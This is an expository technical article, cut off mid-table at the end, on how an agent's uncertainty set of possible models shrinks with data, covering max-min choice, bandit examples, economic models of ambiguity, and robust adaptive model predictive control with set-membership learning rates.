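# Shrinking an agent's uncertainty set as it gathers data

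## Uncertainty sets, worst-case choice and what data can remove

An uncertainty set, which some authors call an ambiguity set, is the collection of models of the world that an agent still considers possible and guards against. The agent may be an aircraft's controller, a robot, an investment program or a person. A model is any description precise enough to predict the outcome of each action, or at least the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Uncertainty sets are used in control engineering, in reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward) and in the economics of decisions under uncertainty.

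As an agent gathers data, it can shrink its uncertainty set by dropping the models that fit its observations badly. It then has less to guard against. This reduces only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. Disturbances, which are outside influences such as wind, sensor noise or a varying load, would still act on the system at every step even if the agent knew the system perfectly.

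### Choosing by the worst case

The standard way to act on an uncertainty set is the max-min rule. The agent finds the worst result each action could have under any model in the set, then takes the action whose worst result is best. If M is the set and V(a, m) is the value of action a when model m is true, the agent picks the a that makes the minimum of V(a, m) over all m in M as large as possible. The technical term for judging actions this way is "pessimism".

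*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives the rule's best-known justification, deriving it from conditions on a person's preferences between gambles. Some of the conditions are ordinary, such as transitivity and continuity, but two are special. Uncertainty aversion means that someone indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as well as either one, because the mixture hedges. Certainty-independence means that mixing both gambles with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person meets all the conditions exactly when she ranks gambles by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. The theorem does not determine how big that set should be.

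A stricter rule than max-min prefers one action to another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* treats the two rules as two notions of rationality based on the same set. The stricter rule often fails to select an action, whereas max-min always selects one, which an agent needs when it must act at the next time step.

Engineers like max-min for a simpler reason. Suppose the true model lies in M. Then the true value of the chosen action cannot be lower than its minimum over M, so the agent has a guaranteed floor before it acts. The property that the truth lies in the set is called coverage, and it may hold always or with a stated probability such as 95%. (Some of the literature uses the word differently: Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, means by coverage how well the data represent the situations that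 matter for the policy under study.)

Guaranteeing a performance floor can lower the agent's actual performance, because false models still in the set can lead it away from the action that is in fact best. This lost performance is excess caution. Narrowing the set can reduce the loss, but if the set no longer contains the true model, the guarantee fails, usually without any outward sign at the time.

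Shrinking the set eases the dilemma, but the agent's actual performance can fall along the way. Its guaranteed floor, the worst-case reward of the action it picks, never falls when it rules out models, because the minimum then covers fewer of them. Suppose action A gives a reward of 5 and action B gives 4 under the true model. Under a false model X, A gives 3 and B gives 3.5. Under another false model Y, A gives 2 and B gives 1. With all three models in the set, the agent picks A. Once it rules out Y, it picks B, which raises its floor from 2 to 3.5 but lowers its actual reward from 5 to 4. It returns to A only when it also rules out X.

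The two main alternatives to max-min are certainty equivalence and optimism. A certainty-equivalent agent acts as if its current best estimate were true. An optimistic agent judges each action by the most favourable model in the set, which draws it towards whatever it has not yet tried. Regret is the usual measure for comparing such agents. It is the total performance lost up to a given time relative to a stated benchmark, usually the best policy for the true model.

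### A safe option and a risky one

An agent repeatedly chooses between a safe option, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky option, whose reward varies between 0 and 1. The risky option's true average reward is 0.6, but the agent does not know this. Each safe choice therefore gives up 0.1 on average. Each model in the agent's uncertainty set is a possible value of the risky option's average, and before any trial the set is the whole range from 0 to 1.

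Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result of probability theory, turns trials into a smaller set. In the form that *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives, the interval reaches √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) to either side of the sample mean after n trials, and it misses the true mean with probability at most δ. For 95% coverage δ is 0.05 and the half-width is √(ln 40 / 2n). If the sample mean happens to sit at 0.6 throughout, the set shrinks like this:

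| Trials of the risky option | Half-width | Worst average in the set | Best average in the set | Pessimist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 1.00 | safe |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.79 | safe |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.74 | safe |
| 185 | just under 0.10 | just over 0.50 | 0.70 | risky |
| 740 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 | risky |

The pessimist switches when the half-width drops below 0.1, which takes about 185 trials. An optimist or a certainty-equivalent agent with the same data would have chosen the risky option from the first row. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the risky option's advantage, so an option worth 0.51 on average would need more than 18,000. Chance can also delay the switch. If the sample mean were 0.57, which is not unusual at these sample sizes, the pessimist would not switch until trial 377.

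The figure of 185 trials is too low for an agent that checks the data after every trial and switches at the first favourable result. The 95% guarantee applies to a single look at a sample size chosen in advance, and repeated checks give the agent many more chances to be misled. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives a simple fix, which is to divide the permitted failure probability δ among all sample sizes and apply Hoeffding's inequality with each share. If sample size n receives δ/(n(n+1)), for example, the switch moves from 185 trials to about 860. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) develops a less conservative method, which divides time into epochs of geometrically growing length and assigns a share of δ to each epoch instead of each sample size. Over long runs, the resulting bound is wider than the single-look interval by a factor that grows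 very slowly, like the square root of log log n.

A 95% interval also misses the true average 5% of the time. If the risky option averaged 0.4 but an unlucky sample produced an interval from 0.52 to 0.72, the agent would choose the risky option expecting at least 0.52 on average and earn 0.4. Further draws from the risky option would then correct the error by lowering the interval. An interval that was too low would not be corrected this way if it led the agent to avoid the risky option, because the agent would gather no more data on it.

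### Caution that blocks its own correction

The table assumes that someone supplies the trials, but a pessimistic agent won't try the risky option itself. At the start, the worst average for that option is 0, so the agent takes the safe 0.5, learns nothing about the risky option, and repeats the same choice every round with the same uncertainty set. Coverage holds throughout and the agent never falls below its floor, but its regret after T rounds is 0.1 × T.

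An agent that uses certainty equivalence can still abandon the better option permanently. Suppose the risky option pays 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, and the agent stays with it as long as the sample mean is at least 0.5. By a standard random-walk calculation, the mean falls below 0.5 at some point with probability 0.4/0.6, or two in three. The agent then switches to the safe option and never returns, because the safe option gives it no information about the risky one. An optimist using the 95% interval is much less likely to leave early. It cannot leave before the eighth trial, and it leaves then only if all eight trials paid nothing, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand runs.

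Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved that the trap is general. They studied a stream of agents, such as customers reading reviews, who each choose once between two options of unknown quality after seeing all earlier results. Each agent may score an option anywhere inside a confidence interval with a fixed confidence level. With a probability that does not vanish as the stream lengthens, nearly all agents choose the worse option, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of agents. Under the best algorithms, it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Pessimists of any degree fail about as often as agents who trust the sample mean. A small share of optimists prevents much of the regret for everyone, because their choices generate the data that the others lack.

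So data that could shrink the set must come from a deliberate experiment, a simulator, a record of other people's choices or a teacher. Acting optimistically is the most direct way to get such data, and in the example it risks little, since the worst result of a trial is a single zero reward. Pessimism is most justified when one bad trial would wreck the machine, but then the agent cannot safely collect the evidence that would let it be less pessimistic.

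### Which uncertainty can shrink

If the trials do arrive, whether the set narrows to one model depends on how the agent thinks its observations are related. Economists have studied this with urns. They say that a person faces ambiguity when she cannot settle on one probability distribution and holds several. Those distributions form an uncertainty set in the sense used here.

Massimo Marinacci's "Learning from ambiguous urns" (2002) covers the favourable case, in which a person draws repeatedly, with replacement, from one urn of unknown composition. According to Marinacci and Massari's summary in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* (2019), her ambiguity fades because every distribution she started with concentrates on the true composition as she updates it on the draws. This requires every distribution to have given the true composition positive weight at the outset.

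*Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) describes an urn of five balls, each black or white. A coin toss fixes the colour of one ball. The person drawing knows only that the other four include at least one black ball and at least one white. If the urn stays the same, she can learn its composition from the draws. In a second version, a new administrator replaces the four balls before every draw, knowing nothing of earlier urns and required only to include at least one ball of each colour. The person drawing can still learn the colour of the coin ball, which stays the same, but past draws give her no information about the next four balls.

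The safe-or-risky example becomes harsher in Epstein and Schneider's model. Suppose 60% of a very long run of draws are black. The person becomes practically certain that the coin ball is black, but the next urn may still hold one to three more black balls, so the chance of drawing black lies between 2/5 and 4/5. A bet that pays 1 on black is worth 0.4 in the worst case, so a pessimist will always choose a sure 0.5 over it, even though the bet has paid 0.6 on average. With a single fixed urn, a few hundred draws would have changed her mind.

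Epstein and Schneider model an investor whose uncertainty set has one part that shrinks with data and one that does not. She takes the mean monthly return on stocks to be θ + λ, where θ is fixed and λ shifts from period to period, for reasons she does not understand, within a band of constant width. After t months, her interval for θ extends b × σ/√t to either side of the sample mean, where σ is the monthly volatility and b reflects how slow she is to reject a hypothesis. This interval narrows slowly. Epstein and Schneider put volatility at 19% a year, from American returns between 1926 and 2004. With b at 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence, those 79 years of data still leave θ uncertain by about 0.35 percentage points a month in each direction. As the interval narrows, she puts more into stocks. In the same market, a Bayesian with a single prior and logarithmic utility invests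 as though his estimate were exact, however short the record behind it, which is another example of certainty equivalence.

After each observation, the investor keeps every hypothesis that makes the data at least a chosen fraction as probable as the best hypothesis does. A hypothesis dropped in one month can therefore return in another, and a surprising draw can widen the set. Heyen (2014), in *Learning under Ambiguity*, objects that rejecting hypotheses after the fact can produce choices that flatly contradict the ambiguity aversion the model is meant to capture. The objection applies to this way of shrinking a set, not to the distinction between fixed and changing urns.

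People do seem to become less wary of ambiguity as they learn. In *Learning under Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Hill and colleagues, 2025), subjects saw varying numbers of draws from an urn before betting on it. The experiment measured their beliefs separately from their attitude to ambiguity, and found that more draws moved the attitude itself towards neutrality.

An uncertainty set can shrink to a single model that is wrong. Marinacci and Massari give the example of a person who thinks an urn is either one-third or two-thirds white when it is in fact three-fifths white. Two-thirds is closer to the truth, and after 100 draws with the expected mix of colours the data favour it over one-third by about a million to one. All her priors then agree and her ambiguity is gone. A max-min agent with these beliefs would count on at least 0.67 from a bet that pays 0.6, and would turn down a sure 0.65 to take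 it. If the urn is half white, both candidates fit equally badly and the ambiguity persists, which at least keeps her careful. Ambiguity also persists when the data don't bear on the difference between the models. If two models of a three-colour urn give the same probability for the first colour but different probabilities for the other two, they fit the data equally well for as long as only the first colour is drawn. The pessimist who has never tried the risky option is in a similar position.

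Massari and Newton (2020) show in *When does ambiguity fade away?* that a rich family of models brings agreement even where it is unwarranted, so allowing every possible proportion does not protect the agent. For most standard families of distributions, and priors that spread some weight over every parameter value, ambiguity fades on any sequence of data whose best-fitting parameters stay bounded, even if the best fit never settles. Someone who wrongly believed that the administrators' urns were all one urn would also grow confident, so the loss of caution is evidence only that data have accumulated under the agent's assumptions, not that those assumptions are correct.

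### Sets that express ignorance and sets kept on purpose

In all these cases the set, or the part of it that shrinks, represents what the agent does not know yet. Designers also build sets that they do not want to shrink. For example, a robot may train in a simulator and then work in a factory, and simulated experience cannot reveal how the factory differs from the simulator.

Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, treat this situation as a robust Markov decision process, a sequential problem in which the transition probabilities may be any in a given set and the agent plans for the worst case. Their set is centred on the training environment, which the agent does not know and learns from experience. The designer fixes the set's size, a number R between 0 and 1. At each step the system follows the training environment with probability 1 − R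 and goes wherever an adversary would send it with probability R. The value of what comes next is therefore (1 − R) times its ordinary expectation plus R times the worst case. Wang and Zou prove that their algorithm converges to the best policy for this set, and does so as fast as the non-robust algorithm to within a constant factor.

The risky option's worst payoff is 0, so the formula values it at 0.6 × (1 − R). When R is 0.1, this value is 0.54, and a fully informed agent takes the risk. When R is 0.2, it is 0.48, and the agent stays with the safe option permanently. The threshold is one-sixth. Staying with the safe option loses 0.1 a round with no benefit if working conditions match training exactly, but gives protection in return for that loss if they don't. Data from training can't show which is the case.

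The same interval can therefore call for opposite treatment, depending on why it is there. An agent that shrinks a deliberately kept margin because its training data look reassuring loses protection it may soon need. Treating ignorance as a permanent margin, on the other hand, keeps the agent cautious when a few hundred trials would have made that caution unnecessary. Many practical sets, including the investor's, contain some of each, and the designer has to specify which part is which because this can't be determined from the data.

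Four questions matter for any agent that acts while its uncertainty set is shrinking. The first is how it updates the set. For example, set-membership estimation keeps exactly the models that could have produced the data under a known bound on the disturbance, while the investor's rule lets rejected hypotheses return. The second is what is guaranteed while the agent is still learning, when the set is wide and a mistake may do serious damage. The third is how quickly the agent recovers the performance lost to excess caution, and who or what supplies the data. The fourth is how the agent behaves if the truth lies outside the set, because the noise exceeds its assumed bound, the system has drifted, or the right model was never included.

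## A constrained controller that discards models its data rule out

Model predictive control (MPC) is used for systems that must stay within hard limits, such as a tank that must not overflow or a motor with a maximum torque. At every time step, the controller measures the system's state, uses a model to plan a few steps ahead and carries out only the first step of the plan. If the model is wrong, a plan that looks safe may break a limit. Robust MPC therefore accepts only plans that respect the limits under every model in an uncertainty set. In standard robust MPC this set never changes, so the controller doesn't become less cautious as it gathers data.

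Robust adaptive MPC shrinks the uncertainty set while the controller runs. *Robust MPC with recursive model update* (Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer) gives a version for linear systems that runs on standard optimisation software, and *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet, 2020) makes it more flexible. Both designs guarantee that the system stays within its limits from the first step, while the controller is still learning.

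### Cutting down the set

The controller is given the form of the system's equations but not all the numbers in them. The next state is A(θ)x + B(θ)u + w, where x is the current state, u is the input that the controller chooses and w is the disturbance. The entries of the matrices A and B depend linearly on θ, a list of unknown constants such as the stiffness of a spring. The designer supplies a polytope (a flat-sided shape such as a box) meant to contain the true θ, and another meant to contain every possible disturbance. If both do, coverage always holds, rather than holding with a probability such as 95%, because neither polytope involves probabilities.

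One example is a system with a single state x, whose next value is θx + u + w. The disturbance w stays between −0.1 and 0.1, and x must not exceed 2. The true value of θ is 1, but the designer knows only that it lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

The controller narrows the range for θ by set-membership estimation. Suppose x is 1, the controller applies no input and the disturbance is 0.05. The controller measures only the next state, 1.05. The disturbance is at most 0.1 in either direction, so θ must lie between 0.95 and 1.15, and a single observation has removed four-fifths of the original interval. At the next step the controller applies an input of 0.65, the disturbance is −0.08 and the state moves to 1.62. This observation alone allows any θ from 0.829 to 1.019. The controller keeps only the values that were also in its previous set, which leaves a range of 0.95 to 1.019.

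The upper end came so close to the true value because the disturbance was near its extreme. A disturbance of −0.1 would have put the upper end at exactly 1. Large disturbances cause problems for methods that average the data, but here they are the most informative.

With several unknowns, each observation cuts pieces off the polytope, and the number of faces can grow without limit. Lorenzen and colleagues reduce the computation by having the designer fix the directions of the faces in advance. After each observation, the controller moves every face inwards as far as possible without excluding a model still consistent with the data. If the faces form a box, the result is the smallest box around the remaining models. The new set includes some models that the data have ruled out, which makes the controller a little more cautious, but it always contains the true model and never extends beyond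 the previous set.

### Planning for every model that remains

To plan safely, the controller predicts a set of states for each future step instead of a single state. Engineers call the sequence of these sets a tube. The tube starts at the measured state, and each later set must contain every state the system could reach from the previous set, under any θ still in the uncertainty set and any permitted disturbance. The controller accepts a plan only if the whole tube stays within the limits.

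In the example, a tube from x = 1 with no input covers 0.4 to 1.6 after one step and 0.1 to 2.5 after two. The state could therefore exceed the limit of 2, so the controller has to act. Once the set of possible θ values has shrunk to the interval from 0.95 to 1.019, the same tube covers 0.85 to 1.12 after one step and 0.71 to 1.24 after two. Even if θ were known, the disturbance would spread the tube from 0.8 to 1.2 after two steps.

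The same check can take the form of tighter constraints. The controller plans with a central model, here θ = 1, and keeps the predicted state some distance inside the limit. At x = 1 that distance is 0.1 for the disturbance, plus the amount by which the largest θ in the set exceeds 1. The largest input it can apply is then 1.9 minus the largest θ:

| Uncertainty set for θ | Margin for the disturbance | Margin for the unknown θ | Largest input at x = 1 |
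|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 to 1.15 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 to 1.019 | 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.881 |
| θ known to be 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

After two observations, the controller has regained 96% of the input it had lost to model uncertainty. It could apply 0.65 at the second step only because the first observation had shrunk the uncertainty set, since the original set would have allowed at most 0.325 at x = 1.05.

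Over a longer plan, a tube built on fixed inputs can widen at every step, because fixed inputs leave out the corrections the controller can make later. The planned input is therefore Kx + v, where the designer fixes the feedback gain K in advance and the controller chooses v each time it plans. With K = −1 and v = 0 in the example, each step multiplies the state by θ − 1, which is at most one half in size, and the tube settles into a band that extends 0.2 either side of zero. With the smallest set in the table, the band extends 0.105 either side.

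For systems with several states, Lorenzen and colleagues give every cross-section the same shape and let the optimiser choose its position and scale. Because the system is linear, the controller needs to check only the corners of each cross-section. Linear programming duality then turns the condition "for every θ in the polytope" into a finite list of linear inequalities. The resulting problem has a quadratic cost and linear constraints, and good solvers exist for problems of this type. Lu and colleagues let each face of the cross-section move separately, so the tube fits the reachable states more closely.

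A plan covers only a few steps, and it can end in a state that is within its limits but that no allowed input can keep there. Suppose the input in the example can be no larger than 0.5 in either direction. If θ is 1.5 and the disturbance stays at its worst, any x above 0.8 grows at every step, even under the strongest opposing input, and eventually passes 2. Both designs therefore require the tube to end in a terminal set, a region where the feedback K alone keeps the system within its limits indefinitely, whichever model in the set is true. Lorenzen and colleagues compute this region once, for the starting set. Lu and colleagues recompute the condition from the current set, and in their simulation the region expanded as models were ruled out. Similarly, once the largest θ in the example is down to 1.15, the strongest opposing input can keep the state below the limit from any x up to 2.

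### A separate estimate for the cost

Under the max-min rule, the worst model would also determine which of the safe plans is best. Lorenzen and colleagues use the set only to decide which plans are admissible, meaning that they stay within the limits for every model in the set. The controller then makes a certainty-equivalent choice among those plans, using a single estimate of θ to predict one trajectory for each and adding up the squared sizes of the predicted states and inputs. Some earlier designs updated the estimate but not the set.

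The controller updates its estimate using least mean squares. After each step, it compares the new state with its prediction and moves the estimate by a small multiple of the error times the previous state. In the example, the first estimate is 1 and the multiplier is 0.2, and the two observations move the estimate to 1.01 and then to 0.991. If an update falls outside the permitted set, the controller uses the nearest point in the set.

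A poor estimate makes the control worse but cannot make the system violate a constraint. Lorenzen and colleagues also limit how much worse the control can get. They show that, over any period, the total squared size of the state is at most the sum of constant multiples of the squared starting state, the squared error of the first estimate, and the total squared disturbance that actually occurred. An earlier version of their scheme used the worst case to measure performance too, so its bound depended on the disturbances the designer considered possible, even when the actual ones were tiny.

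### Why a safe plan always remains

A controller that follows one safe plan after another might still reach a state from which no safe plan exists. This cannot happen under recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it has one at every later step.

Suppose the controller plans once a day, and yesterday's plan was a tube of ten cross-sections ending in the terminal set. After the first step, the system landed in the first predicted cross-section, because the true θ was in the set and the disturbance was within its bound. Today the controller can drop that step, keep the rest of the plan, and add a last step in which the feedback K holds the system inside the terminal set. The remaining cross-sections are unchanged, so they still respect the limits. Each also still contains everything reachable from the one before, because the controller checked this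 for every model in yesterday's set and today's set contains no others. The shifted plan is therefore valid today. The controller may find a better one, but it always has at least this one, and the same argument applies tomorrow.

The argument depends on the sets being nested. If today's set contained a model that yesterday's lacked, the controller would not have checked the old plan against it. These designs therefore never readmit a rejected model, unlike Epstein and Schneider's investor. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (Köhler, Andina and colleagues, 2019) includes a faster version that describes the set as a cube. A cube centred on the surviving models can stick out of the previous cube when those models are spread widely in one direction and narrowly in another, so the update shifts the new cube back inside the old one.

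The proof also needs a correct bound on the disturbance and a constant θ, since otherwise an intersection may discard the true model. Lorenzen and colleagues handle a θ that drifts no faster than a known rate by widening the set slightly at every step. The proof also requires a starting state from which some plan is safe for every model in the original set. In the example with inputs of at most 0.5, the controller cannot start from x = 1 because it has no such plan there, even though the true θ is 1 and full braking would bring the state down to 0.6 or less in one step.

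The gain K must also stabilise every model in the starting set. With one state, this is possible only if the interval for θ is narrower than 2. Lorenzen and colleagues concede that classical adaptive control doesn't need such a strong assumption, but they consider it generally unavoidable when the state must be guaranteed to stay within its limits.

*Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) replaces the common gain with one that suits the current estimate. As the set shrinks, the controller recomputes the gain, the shape of the tube and the terminal set, which takes extra computation. It treats the gap between the estimated and the true model as part of the disturbance, so the combined disturbance can be large when the set is wide. In the example, if x had to stay between −2 and 2, the combined disturbance could reach 1.1 at the outset, eleven times the real one. The method assumes that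 every model in the starting set has a terminal set that can withstand this combined disturbance.

Changing the gain also means the shifted-plan argument no longer holds, because the previous plan relied on the previous gain. If the updated planning problem has no solution, Dey and Bhasin's controller therefore returns to the previous estimate and gain, for which the argument still holds. It keeps the smaller uncertainty set, enlarged if necessary to include the previous estimate.

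### Gains and computing costs in simulation

Köhler and colleagues simulated a mass on a spring with a damper. The controller had to move the mass back and forth between positions 0 and 1 without leaving the range from −0.1 to 1.1. It was given only ranges for the spring's stiffness (0.5 to 1.5) and the damping (0.1 to 0.3). They report that their adaptive controller tracked the target significantly better than a robust controller with a fixed uncertainty set, but they show the improvement only in a plot, without giving a number.

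The set-up favoured adaptation. The true stiffness was 0.5 and the true damping 0.3, a corner of the set and as far from its centre as possible. Holding the mass at position 1 takes a steady force equal to the stiffness, so a controller that kept to the central model would calculate twice the right force. The fixed controller also never updated its estimate, so the comparison mixes the benefit of a smaller set with the benefit of a better prediction of cost. Separating them would require a controller that updated only its estimate.

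Learning added about 2% to the computing time, since the update of the cube takes only a few small linear programs. Lu and colleagues likewise found that updating the set took 2% of the total in one of their simulations. Most of the expense of robust adaptive MPC lies in the tube. Köhler and colleagues compared several ways of building one around the first plan of their simulation:

| How the controller builds the tube | Variables to optimise | Inequalities | Size of the last cross-section |
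|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape, exact spread (the Lorenzen design) | 18,173 | 18,228 | 0.75 |
| Faces that move separately (an earlier Lu design) | 266 | 1,092 | 0.83 |
| Fixed shape, bounded spread (the Köhler design) | 30 | 1,092 | 0.87 |
| The same with a cruder bound | 30 | 336 | 2.48 |
| No tube, ordinary MPC | 14 | 84 | none |

A larger tube forces the plan to stay further inside the limits. The Köhler design bounds the tube's growth with a few numbers that take little computation. Its tube is 16% wider than the Lorenzen design's, but it uses about one six-hundredth as many variables. The cruder bound makes the tube nearly three times as wide again, which could easily cancel what the controller gains by learning. Köhler and colleagues warn that such trade-offs vary greatly from problem to problem.

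The differences can also be much smaller in practice than the variable counts suggest. On a system with two states and three unknowns, Lu and colleagues measured about 0.31 seconds a step for their own design and 0.32 for the Lorenzen design. In both cases, setting up the problem in modelling software took more than half of the time. The uncertainty set had shrunk to 18.3% of its original size after 100 steps with either design, so the tube used by Lu and colleagues did not speed up learning, but it did allow a larger terminal set.

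### When safe operation yields poor data

The pessimist in the safe-or-risky example learned nothing from its safe choices. An MPC controller can learn from cautious operation, because the same θ governs every state. In the one-state example, however, the controller's job is to hold x near zero, and the closer it does so, the more slowly it learns. A single observation at state x narrows θ to an interval of width 0.2/|x|. At x = 1 the width is 0.2, but at x = 0.05 it is 4, which is wider than the set the controller began with. Such an observation can still trim the set if the disturbance is close to its extreme. If the disturbance is uniform over its range and the controller holds x so close to zero that only the latest disturbance remains, observations that trim an already narrow set are 20 times rarer than at x = 1.

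The controller may never learn some facts. Suppose the input's strength, b, is also unknown, so that the next x is θx + bu + w. If the controller always applies u = −x, the next state is (θ − b)x + w, and the data depend only on the difference between θ and b. A system with θ = b = 1 and one with θ = b = 1.2 will fit the data equally well however long the controller runs. The three-colour urn posed the same problem while only the first colour was drawn.

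Persistent excitation rules this out. It requires the data to vary, over every stretch of a certain length, by at least a fixed amount in every direction that matters for the unknowns. If θ is the only unknown, the sum of x² over each stretch must exceed some fixed positive number. If b is also unknown, the pairs of x and u must not all lie along one line through zero. When the data meet this condition and the disturbances come arbitrarily close to every part of the boundary the designer assumed, the uncertainty set shrinks to the true θ with probability one. Lu and colleagues proved that this also holds when the directions of the set's faces are fixed. Safety and stability don't depend on excitation, so a controller without it stays within its limits but may remain too cautious.

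Lorenzen and colleagues simulated a controller with an added constraint that its recent inputs must vary enough. The set for three unknowns shrank towards a single point, but the state and the input cycled endlessly. The controller shifted the cycle away from the limit on the state, so it broke no constraints. Requiring large inputs also makes the optimisation awkward, because large positive and large negative inputs both satisfy the requirement but the moderate ones in between do not. The controller had to solve two problems at every step and use the better solution, which raised the median solver time from 0.068 to 0.10 seconds.

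Lu and colleagues replaced the constraint with a bonus in the controller's objective that rewards the excitation predicted along the plan. The designer chooses the bonus's weight. Unlike a constraint, the bonus can never make the planning problem unsolvable. In the comparison on three unknowns, the set had shrunk after 100 steps to 18.5% of its original size with the constraint, 16.6% with the bonus, and 18.3% with neither. The constraint tripled the computing time to 0.95 seconds a step, while the bonus raised it by a tenth.

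Those gains are small, and the percentages appear to be volumes, which understate how much uncertainty remains for planning. A box with 16.6% of its original volume still has sides averaging 55% of their original length. In a longer run with the bonus, the set shrank to 30% of its original size after one step, 12.8% after 100 steps, 1.5% after 1,000 and 0.25% after 5,000. The proof of stability covers only a controller without the bonus, so Lu and colleagues suggest switching the bonus off after a finite time.

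Dual control, an idea that A. A. Feldbaum set out in 1960, means choosing inputs partly for the information they provide. An ideal dual controller would account for the future shrinking of its uncertainty set and disturb the system only when the expected information was worth the disruption, so it would need neither a constraint nor a bonus. Lorenzen and colleagues point out that this generally leads to intractable optimisation problems, and that even the optimal inputs need not reveal every parameter. For example, a controller that only has to hold x near zero with u = −x doesn't need to learn whether θ and b are both 1 or both 1.2. The difference matters once the target moves to x = 1, because holding x there takes no steady input if both are 1 and an input of about −0.17 if both are 1.2.

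## How fast the set shrinks: a study on a Boeing 747 model

Lu and colleagues proved that the uncertainty set eventually narrows to the true model, but their proof does not establish how long this takes, and so how long a controller stays too cautious. In *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (2024), Li, Yu and colleagues gave the first rates for linear systems with a finite amount of data. They measured a set's size by its diameter, the largest distance between any two models in it. After T observations, the diameter is roughly proportional to 1/T. The usual alternative, a confidence region around a least-squares estimate, shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T.

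### Extremes and averages

The one-state system from the previous section explains the difference. Its next state is θx + u + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose that x is 1 at every observation, and that w is uniformly distributed and independent from step to step. Each observation then gives a reading of θ that is off by w. As before, disturbances near their limits rule out the most models, so the lowest and highest disturbances so far alone determine the set.

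The chance that one disturbance falls within a small distance ε of a limit is proportional to ε, so the closest of T disturbances to each limit is typically about 1/T of the range away. Least squares averages the readings, and the average of T independent errors shrinks only as 1/√T.

| Observations | Average width of the set | Width of a 90% least-squares interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.060 |
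| 100 | 0.0040 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0060 |
| 10,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0019 |

Halving the set takes twice as much data, while halving the least-squares interval takes four times as much. The set always contains the true θ, but the interval misses it one time in ten.

### What the rate requires

Coverage requires only a correct bound on the disturbance. To prove a rate, Li and colleagues also assume that the disturbances are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero, and that each component stays between −w_max and w_max. The bound must also be tight, so that for any ε > 0, each component has a positive probability q(ε) of falling within ε of each limit. For a uniform disturbance, q(ε) = ε/(2w_max).

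The states and inputs must stay bounded and satisfy a probabilistic form of persistent excitation. This means that, whatever has happened so far, the next state and input must have at least a fixed probability of being sizeable in any given direction. A robust MPC controller can meet the excitation condition by adding a small random input at every step, without the awkward constraint that Lorenzen and colleagues used.

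The main theorem divides the data into windows of m steps and bounds the probability that the set's diameter still exceeds a chosen δ. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first bounds the chance that the data in some window vary too little, and it falls exponentially with m. The second bounds the chance that no window rules out a model that is wrong by about δ, and it is proportional to (1 − q(cδ)) raised to the power T/m. The constant c is smaller when the data vary less or the state has more components. Since m needs to grow only about as fast as the logarithm of T, the number of windows grows almost as fast as T.

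The proof has to account for feedback. Each state depends on earlier disturbances, so the times at which the data are informative depend on them too. Previous rates covered only regression problems without this dependence. For each direction in which a model could be wrong, Li and colleagues find the first time in each window when the state and input are large enough to expose the error. Whether that time has arrived depends only on the past, so the next disturbance is still independent of the past. With probability at least q(cδ), that disturbance is extreme enough to rule the model out.

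When q(ε) is proportional to ε, as it is for uniform and truncated Gaussian disturbances, the theorem simplifies. For a system with n states and k inputs, the diameter is with high probability at most a constant times n^1.5 × (n + k)² / T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The least-squares error scales as √(n + k)/√T, which grows far more slowly with system size. With four states and two inputs, the size-dependent factors are 288 for set-membership estimation and about 2.4 for least squares. If the hidden constants were equal, the set-membership bound would fall below the least-squares error only after about 14,000 observations.

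The simulations suggest a much milder dependence on size than the bound implies. Li and colleagues generated random systems with 5 to 25 states and no inputs, for which the bound grows as n^3.5. By that bound, going from 5 states to 25 could multiply the diameter by up to 280. In 1,000-step runs, the sets did not scale much worse than the least-squares regions. Li and colleagues suspect the steep dependence in the bound comes from their method of proof.

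### Disturbances that rarely reach their limits

In 2018 Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method can learn a linear system faster than 1/√T when the disturbances are Gaussian. The 1/T rate does not contradict this, because it requires bounded disturbances and Gaussian ones are unbounded. A large enough Gaussian disturbance could explain any observation under any model, so no observation rules a model out. Set-membership estimation therefore does not converge in this case, and Li and colleagues recommend least squares instead.

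With a Gaussian cut off at a limit, the set shrinks at a rate of 1/T in theory, but the advantage over least squares may take very long to appear. In the one-state example with x at 1, the set becomes narrower than the 90% least-squares interval after about 100 observations if the Gaussian is cut at two standard deviations, about 18,000 if it is cut at three, and about 20 million if it is cut at four. Li and colleagues cut their Gaussian at two standard deviations in the Boeing simulation, which favours their method.

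Independence is also a strong assumption. Li and colleagues give wind gusts as an example of disturbances that are bounded in practice, but a gust can last for many time steps, which makes successive disturbances dependent. The set would still contain the true model, since that doesn't require independence, but the proven rate would no longer apply.

### When the bound is unknown

An engineer who doesn't know the true limit can choose one that is certainly large enough. The set then keeps its coverage but stops shrinking too early. Li and colleagues prove that it settles within a region whose diameter is at most proportional to the gap between the assumed and true bounds, multiplied by √n. In the one-state example, where the designer starts with the range from 0.5 to 1.5 and θ is 1, the cost is easy to calculate:

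| Assumed bound on w (true bound 0.1) | Values of θ that remain after unlimited data at x = 1 |
|---|---|
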